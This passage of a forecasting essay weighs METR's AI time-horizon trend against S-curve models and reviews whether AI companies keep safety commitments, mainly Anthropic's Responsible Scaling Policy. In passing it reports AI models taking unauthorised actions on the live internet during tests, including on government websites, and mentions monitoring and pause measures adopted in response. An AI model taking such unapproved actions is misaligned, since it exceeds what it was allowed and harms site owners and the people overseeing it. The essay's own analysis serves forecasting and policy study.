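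They also prove a theorem about why this could fool people. It concerns the product of $k$ S-curves, one for each technology, that level off one after another. Before the first one starts to level off, each grows roughly like $e^x$, so the product grows roughly like $e^{kx}$. Growth slows each time a curve levels off, but it stops only after the last one does. A forecaster looking at the product could see something like an exponential for a long time, although every component was going to stop growing.

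The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error. The last column takes the square root, which gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.4 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 203.7 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.8 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.7 | 54 |

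Ge and colleagues say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and ask others to check which model does better as data come in.

### Problems with the S-curve

The errors in that table are in minutes, so the newest AIs have almost all the influence. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and the original GPT-4 had 5.4, so the same percentage error counts about a thousand times as much for the newer model. An S-curve that passes close to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a ceiling near 200 minutes and a turning point in June 2025, would give GPT-4 a horizon of well under half a minute. That is more than ten times too short, but the error is only about five minutes. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm, where a tenfold miss is serious whether the horizon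 is long or short. METR's line is therefore judged in the table by a standard it wasn't fitted to, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

They also judged each curve on the same 15 AIs they had fitted it to. An S-curve has three adjustable numbers and METR's line has two, so a closer fit is weak evidence that the S-curve will predict better. They call this unavoidable with so few data points, but they could have fitted the curve without the last few AIs and checked how well it predicted them.

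The 15 AIs don't include Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had published an estimate in December 2025. Its horizon on the same task set was 289 minutes, already above the implied ceiling. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one model couldn't have settled whether the ceiling was right, but including it would probably have moved the turning point later. METR doesn't fit S-curves, partly because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

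The biggest weakness is in the explanation. The model allows for only two sources of progress, so it has to plateau once both have flattened. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough of that size is likely. The forecast depends on that judgment, because someone who expects a third source can accept their analysis of the first two and still expect the trend to continue.

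By November 2026, AI doing AI research was a good candidate, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to it. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes METR's assessment, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

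Some economists had argued that extra research labour would achieve little because companies would run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the strong versions of this prior, but not a shortage that takes effect later, which he had always found more plausible.

### What happened after the forecast

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper came out. Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

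That estimate comes from the newer task set, on which GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than on the older one. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion puts it at a little over five hours, about the bottom of the interval. A forecaster who thought this result five times as likely under the trend as under the S-curve would lower the S-curve's weight from 25% to about 6%. Results from later models removed most of the remaining doubt. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

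The model with two sources of progress needs to be judged separately because it predicted no plateau before the second half of 2026. It put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and a component can at most double after its inflection point. Base ability had passed its inflection point 18 months earlier and had little left to add. The plateau should therefore be no higher than about twice the mid-2026 forecast. The forecast follows METR's seven-month trend up to then, which gives at most 10 hours for mid-2026, so the plateau would be at 20 hours or lower.

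In November METR published its update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The new task set has longer tasks, so the comparison with 20 hours is rough. The growth rate is harder to explain away, since under the theory it should have been falling by then.

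These results are about tasks a program can check. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can verify the answer, which would explain why judgement is lagging. According to Naam, horizons for real work at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. So a plateau on messier work remains possible, but anyone who expects one should name the data series that would show it.

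### Testing the trend as well

METR's trend depends on an assumption too. Its logistic curve treats every doubling of human time as making a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve $f$, the same for every AI:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

As in METR's equation, $p_j(t)$ is AI $j$'s chance of success and $\alpha_j$ is its ability. If METR's assumption is right, $f$ should be a straight line. It nearly is over most of the range, but it is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that took people 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the AIs than one that took 3, so the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is comparatively easy.

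To check that they weren't fitting noise, they split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those AIs fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

The exponential trend remains despite all this. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted an ability score, the $\alpha_j$ from a more elaborate version of their model, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the score matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$).

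The flat stretch makes some of the progress in 2023 and 2024 look larger than it was, but it can't explain the fast growth since. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the newer task set, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, all above the flat stretch. The exact pace is uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

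Nobody knows whether $f$ stays straight for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If it is flat there, horizons will rise quickly even if the AIs improve little. If it is steep, horizons will seem to plateau even if the AIs improve steadily. A forecaster who sees the trend bend in this range should check the ability score before counting the bend as evidence for any theory about AI.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling time, but it could not test a possible bias that ErnestScribbler points out. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong.

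### Choosing which trend to extend

Forecasters who trusted the trend still had to decide how far back to start measuring it. The table starts from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 and extends it at three rates that METR published in January 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | 50% horizon at end of 2026 | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 22 hours | July 2028 |
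| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year changes the forecast for the end of 2026 more than fivefold. In January 2026, Cotra estimated that the long-run pace implied a little under 20 hours by December, but raised the median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. METR's November update reported a working week, which is closest to the middle row of the table.

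*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) shows the effect on longer forecasts. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because of METR's new task set and partly because new models stayed on the faster trend. Their median dates for an "automated coder", which a company would value more than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. The shorter doubling time was only one of the causes, as Kokotajlo also lowered the estimated 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

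The fastest rate, fitted to data since 2024, also had problems. It uses fewer than the 11 record-setting models in the new task set, and changing the tasks alone moved the estimate from 109 days to 89. The rate since 2023 uses more models, and its interval of 107 to 161 days excludes the old seven-month pace, so it was a reasonable choice in January even without hindsight.

Theories that predict acceleration can fail the same test. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) revisits an argument that much more reinforcement learning might produce an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate of every 210 days but far too slow to reach 8 hours by August.

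### Earlier predictions of levelling off

Forecasters have expected other trends to flatten, with mixed results. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, collects several cases and ranks the Pennsylvania paper first among S-curves that leveled off too early. That ranking is a bit harsh, because the paper said it wasn't making a forecast.

Solar power is the most famous case of a trend continuing after it was projected to stop. For years, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed annual installations levelling off or even falling, but they kept growing, from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to about 600 in 2024. The agency calls its projections scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts, which could excuse one miss but not a long run of misses in the same direction.

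The United Nations did something similar with birth rates. In countries where they were falling steadily, it kept projecting that the decline would slow, and each new projection had to start from a lower point. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 and may now have flattened, while the rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. A birth rate can't go below zero, so the theory behind the projections was sound, but it gave no reason for the slowdown to begin in the year of the projection.

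Aircraft speeds did level off. The official speed record for a jet, about 3,500 km/h, dates from 1976. Alexander describes three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its physical limit and a better one replaced it. After the last one, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Someone who correctly identified the limits of propellers and predicted that aircraft speeds would plateau there would have been wrong, because jets came next. The forecast from base and reasoning ability has the same weakness.

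Processor clock speeds also hit a limit. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, more than fifty times as fast. Over the next twenty years, the top speed of desktop chips less than doubled. Heat caused the slowdown. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. Engineers had kept power use manageable by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but in the early 2000s leaking current stopped them from lowering the voltage much further. Intel's Pat Gelsinger had warned in 2001 that, if the trend continued, chips would give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005.

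Gelsinger's warning had something that the solar and birth-rate projections lacked. Engineers could measure how much heat a chip produced and how much a cooling system could remove, without looking at the trend in clock speeds, and the two measurements together gave a date. For any quantity that grows exponentially, the calculation is

$$T=D\,\log_2\frac{L}{x}$$

where $x$ is the current level, $L$ the limit, $D$ the doubling time and $T$ the time left. The limit doesn't have to be precise. Suppose someone showed that current training methods can't produce an AI with a horizon above 1,000 hours. From 40 hours, at one doubling every 3.6 months, the trend would have about 17 months left. If the true limit were 2,000 hours, it would last only 3.6 months longer.

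An AI forecaster who expects a shortage of electricity, chips or money can do this calculation for that resource. They also need to ask what would replace it, as jets replaced propellers. The argument that reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of computing power passes the first part of this test because it includes a hard limit and a date, 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, so one would have to appear within a year for the argument to hold.

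### Lindy's law

Without a measured limit, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer who knows nothing else has probably not arrived at a special moment. If they are equally likely to arrive at any point in the life of a trend, and the trend is $t$ years old, then

$$P(\text{it ends within } s \text{ years})=\frac{s}{t+s}$$

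This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. If the AI trend started in 2019, it is seven years old, and the distribution gives it a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years.

Astral Codex Ten says that on this reasoning the trend should last another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median, since $s/(t+s)$ equals one half when $s=t$. The mean is infinite because the distribution gives so much probability to extremely long durations. With an exponent of 2, the mean would be seven more years, but the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 40%. Alexander admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means for AI, and the argument provides no way to determine the exponent.

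The starting date matters even more. The faster pace began in 2024, so a forecaster could equally say the current trend is two years old.

| Age of the trend | Ends within 1 year | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years (from 2019) | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| 2 years (from 2024) | 33% | 50% | 71% |

A return to seven-month doublings would end the trend that began in 2024 but not the one that began in 2019. The first row is relevant to someone asking whether AI will keep improving exponentially, and the second to someone relying on a doubling every four months.

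In both rows, "ends" means any change in the growth rate, including a speed-up like the one in 2024, so the chance that progress levels off within two years is lower than 22% or 50%. The law also applies only when forecasters know nothing about the process, and AI forecasters know quite a lot about spending and data centres. For a two-year forecast, the 22% is close to the 25% default weight for a structural prior, but it comes from a different argument and shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. A forecaster who wants to give a plateau much more weight than that needs a limit they can measure.

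## Testing the expectation that AI companies will hold back

A forecaster can test a theory that growth must stop by looking for a physical limit. No such limit supports the expectation that AI companies will hold back, so a forecaster has to look at what companies did when holding back required a large sacrifice. Anthropic is the best-documented case. In 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a detailed policy on when it would hold back, and in 2026 it withdrew the part that required the largest sacrifice.

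### Why companies might hold back

AI companies can benefit from restraint. Anthropic's chief executive makes the strongest case for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he describes a "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice, gains recruits, customers and good press from it, and rivals copy the practice to compete. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

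Staff also have values of their own and can leave. Companies have reason to fear regulation, because a careless company invites strict rules, while one with a workable safety practice can hope that lawmakers will copy it. Companies may also want to avoid embarrassment. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the latest rewrite of its policy, describes the original hope that companies would work hard to meet a standard they had publicly set themselves.

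All these benefits have to outweigh what restraint costs. As a rough model, a company keeps a promise when

$$C-B<\min(qL,\;R)$$

where $C$ is the cost of keeping it, $B$ is what the company gains in recruits, customers and goodwill, $q$ is the chance that a breach becomes known, $L$ is the loss if it does, and $R$ is the loss from openly rewriting the promise. The right-hand side is a minimum because a company that doesn't want to keep its promise can choose the cheaper way out. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and people who believe in a promise may keep it at a loss. But the model gives a forecaster four things to find out: what restraint costs, who can see a breach, who can enforce the rule, and who can rewrite it. It also implies that even a huge penalty for breaking a promise does little if rewriting it is cheap.

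### What restraint costs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of *if-then commitments*, meaning promises to add safeguards or pause if an AI reaches a stated capability. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined.

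On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the mechanisms it had counted on in 2023.

| What Anthropic hoped for | Its assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time | Worked for ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025 |
| Other companies would adopt similar policies | Worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months |
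| Reaching a threshold would create agreement about the risk | Mostly failed, because it was unclear whether models had crossed the thresholds |
| Governments would help with safeguards too hard for one company | Failed so far, because government action was slow |

The successes required comparatively little sacrifice. The main ASL-3 safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky describes teams across the company working to keep the classifiers fast, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and get resellers of Anthropic's models to run the classifiers too. He believes Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to trick into giving this kind of help without something like the policy. But the company could keep selling its models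 throughout, and it describes the costs as reasonable.

The next level would have been much more burdensome. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to mean protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from state-backed hackers. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of such security "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that protection in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company so severely that the effect would be similar.

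Anthropic says it made the change because the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused and the others didn't, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a model able to accelerate AI research dramatically and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risks are contained, and Anthropic can't yet match those competitors.

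A forecaster should read AI companies' promises to hold back as applying when restraint would put them at little competitive disadvantage, either because no rival is close behind or because every rival is holding back too. Neither situation is likely. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so clear evidence of a long lead would be unusual.

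### Who can see a breach

Forecasters usually have to rely on a company's own judgement of whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's old policy gave it a strong reason to judge that its models hadn't, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. These judgements were also becoming harder to make. Two weeks before it dropped the commitment to pause, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

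Such pressure makes a reassuring statement weaker evidence, even if everyone involved is honest. As an invented example, suppose a company would announce that its model is below the threshold 95% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio for "the model has crossed" is 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, so the announcement should lower a forecaster's probability that the model has crossed from 50% to 39%. If the company had no reason to lean either way, and would wrongly announce "below" only 20% of the time, the same announcement would lower that probability to 17%.

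Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest once an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggered a pause. There has been one good test of this since. Version 3.0's main threshold for AI research is AI that doubles the pace of progress, roughly how Anthropic had defined the highest research threshold in the old policy. On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the commitment to pause, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

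This fits Karnofsky's account, but METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled came out in the same month, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such information. It's also unclear whether the old rule would have required a pause yet, because it concerned the abilities of particular models. Still, the timing is uncomfortable for anyone who had relied on the commitment, because Anthropic removed it months before the company might have had to act on it.

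Breaches of broader promises are even harder to see. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company met 52% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

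Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public documentation, so the study doesn't show that companies break half their promises. A company that protected its weights well but kept the details secret would score zero. Secrecy is often sensible in security, and except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish anything. The 17% amounts to 8 of 48 checks (three indicators for each of 16 companies). The true share of security promises that the companies kept could be 17% or anything higher.

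The scoring was also generous in other ways. Companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images, and a company could earn a point for a constructive step even if it took others that undermined the commitment. The study also cannot show whether companies acted because of their promises. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 76% of the time before discussing the rest, which suggests that some of the promises were vague.

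A forecaster can learn more from the pattern across the indicators than from the average. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, the same incentive that led Anthropic to publish its Cybench scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented arrangements for sharing non-public safety information with the government. So companies visibly did the things that also helped them sell, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether they did the rest.

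A pause would also be hard to verify. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of a coordinated pause, but warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026). It added that the incentive to defect quietly would be enormous.

### Who can enforce the rule

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. The board and a trust that helps oversee the company are told afterwards, and the decision needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already adding to the risk. An outside firm checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Other companies' frameworks also leave the judgement to the company, although some state laws now require developers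 to publish such frameworks and follow them.

Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three disputes in 2025 and 2026 that show what happens when a rule gets in the way of a release. The article is based on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies, so it looks for violations and has no reason to count the releases that followed the rules.

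- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as its first model with "high" hacking capability. Under its framework this appeared to require safeguards against the model itself acting against its developers' intentions, and OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the standard. Its reply was that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.
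- **Google** updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 in the same month. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, but that is an inference.
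- **xAI** published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. It replied that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%.

Each company went ahead with its model, arguing that its rule didn't cover the model or that earlier work already satisfied the rule. None announced that it was breaking its rule. Some of these arguments may be right. Outsiders can't check Google's, and OpenAI's may reflect what it originally meant. But each company made the final decision itself, and nobody else could hold the model back while the question was open.

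xAI's rule was the easiest to test because it contained a number. That allowed outsiders to spot the problem within days, but it didn't stop the release. In terms of the model above, a precise rule raises $q$, the chance that people notice a breach. It doesn't help much if $L$, the loss that follows, stays small.

Three cases chosen by a campaign group aren't a sound basis for estimating how often companies comply with their frameworks. But they show that a forecaster who expects a company to comply should ask how it could argue that its framework doesn't apply.

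### Who can rewrite it

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust. No outsider has a veto. Between September 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic revised the policy seven times, or about once every four and a half months. Many of the revisions were minor, and some added oversight. In April 2026, for example, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk assessments. But three revisions loosened a requirement at about the time it was becoming inconvenient:

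- In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Version 2.0, in October, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's reason was that the short interval led to rushed testing.
- In May 2025, the month in which it activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft by them wouldn't much affect the risk.
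- In February 2026, when its leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, it dropped the commitment to pause.

Each reason is plausible on its own. A forecaster can still notice that the text of a promise is most likely to change shortly before it becomes hard to keep, without deciding whether Anthropic was acting in good faith.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024. They argued that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing companies that pay for training won't accept safety rules that cut into their returns. The prediction had no date or probability, so it can't be scored properly. It was right about the commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped 19 months later, but wrong, or at least premature, about the rest of the policy. Anthropic kept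 its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. "Easily" is debatable, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year.

Critics see the rewrite as a broken promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He treats the change as a question of whether anyone can trust the company's word. Gallagher thinks that if the most safety-conscious company treats its commitments this way, the others will follow.

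Karnofsky defends Anthropic by arguing that the policy was always a first draft and that the company had kept the right to revise it. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving many people the impression that it had made a binding commitment. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals because staff work hard to meet them, while an impossible goal distorts the company's assessment of its own risks.

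Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, started out closer to the critics and became more positive. They point out that earlier versions already had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They value the new requirement to publish regular risk reports, and think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

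People on both sides of this argument doubt that a company would pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely before the change, and Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. If they are right, forecasters who relied on the 2023 text were already overestimating the chance of a pause before the rewrite made this visible.

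### Restraint that did happen

Companies do sometimes hold back. The clearest case of an if-then commitment working as its designers intended is Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic had not shown that its model was dangerous, but it acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

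In spring 2026 Anthropic went further and limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model could find and exploit software flaws. This meant giving up sales, at least for a while. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This is what a race to the top would look like, but it could also mean that both companies faced the same problem and found the same answer.

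The limited release meant that fewer people had access for some months, but Anthropic kept building stronger models. By the summer it had Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and in November it released Mythos 5.2. The limited release should therefore affect a forecast of misuse by the public much more than a forecast of what AI can do inside the company. For this reason, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models as well as public ones.

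Incidents led to more restraint. After its models took unauthorised actions in tests, Anthropic paused some AI work and then resumed most of it with new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. OpenAI set up an automatic pause for when staff can't resolve an alert about a model's activity within 30 minutes. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also acted in unintended ways on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

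That suspension was broad, and Anthropic disclosed the embarrassing facts itself. But it interrupted testing, not sales or the training of the next model, so Anthropic probably gave up little compared with what it would lose in a pause. The suspension also came after the harm, which Anthropic considered minimal. A forecaster can expect companies to react to their own incidents without expecting them to prevent the first one.

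The largest sacrifice came on 30 November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Amodei presented the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the description of six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race.

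This counts against the simplest version of Hermle and Leicht's argument. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. One day's price movement can have many causes, but investors didn't panic. The reputational mechanism may also have played a role. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics had just declared that it was not a safe AI company.

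The delay is still small compared with the trend. At one doubling of the time horizon every 3.6 months, six weeks is about 0.4 of a doubling, so the company's horizon on any given date would be about 23% shorter than without the delay. The effect on a forecast of the best AI from *any* company could be close to zero, because a rival may reach the same horizon first. Anthropic itself conceded in June that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI's position that month was that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

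Like version 3.0 of the policy, Amodei's November proposals separate what Anthropic recommends for every company from what it will do alone. The essay recommends that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a wait of 14 days. The weaker standard a company adopts alone is a better guide to what it will do than the stricter one it recommends for everyone.

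### What to forecast

The default weight of 25% for a structural prior doesn't apply to claims about what companies will do, and "companies will hold back" is too broad a claim for a single probability. The starting probabilities below are judgements based on the cases in this section, and a reasonable forecaster could set most of them ten percentage points higher or lower. They apply to forecasts about the next year, before the forecaster has looked at the particular company.

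| Claim | Starting probability | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A company that publishes safety reports on a schedule issues the next one roughly on time | 85% | Anthropic published its August report as promised, but xAI finished its framework six months late |
| A company activates promised safeguards when it can keep selling the model | 75% | ASL-3 in 2025, set against the disputes at OpenAI and xAI |
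| At least one leading company delays or restricts a model by weeks or months for safety reasons | 90% | Several cases in 2026 |
| A company keeps an expensive commitment unchanged until it has to act on it | 25% | The commitment to pause and the narrowed ASL-3 security standard |
| A leading company stops training stronger models for six months or more, with a rival close behind and no legal requirement | 5% | No known case, and Anthropic calls a halt infeasible |

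The evidence is strongest for published reports and for safeguards that let the company keep selling its product, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an unusual number of staff who care about these risks and an unusual amount of reputation to lose. For a company like xAI, 75% is too high. Anthropic also sets and grades many of its own goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early, but the company had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching.

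The 90% is high because only one company has to act and a delay of a few weeks is enough. It would be a mistake to use it to support the 5%. The two forecasts are worded similarly but differ greatly in how much companies would have to give up, and many people who argue that "companies will hold back" shift from one to the other without noticing.

The 5% estimate is the least certain number in the table, since nobody has seen a company reach a threshold with a commitment to pause still in force. Anthropic's current delay will provide some evidence. If the company extends it well past January while OpenAI keeps releasing stronger models, the estimate should at least double. If Anthropic resumes on schedule, the estimate should hardly change, because a company could easily end a six-week delay on time whether or not it would pause for six months.

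## Testing the expectation that regulators or public alarm will intervene

Forecasters who doubt that companies will restrain themselves often expect a regulator to step in. This institutional prior holds only if the regulator detects the problem, has the authority to stop it, uses that authority, and acts before the harm happens. Regulators in other industries have failed to meet different conditions, so it helps to identify which one decided each case before turning to AI.

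### Three cases outside AI

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, and did so for the MAX. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and many FAA staff didn't know. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017.

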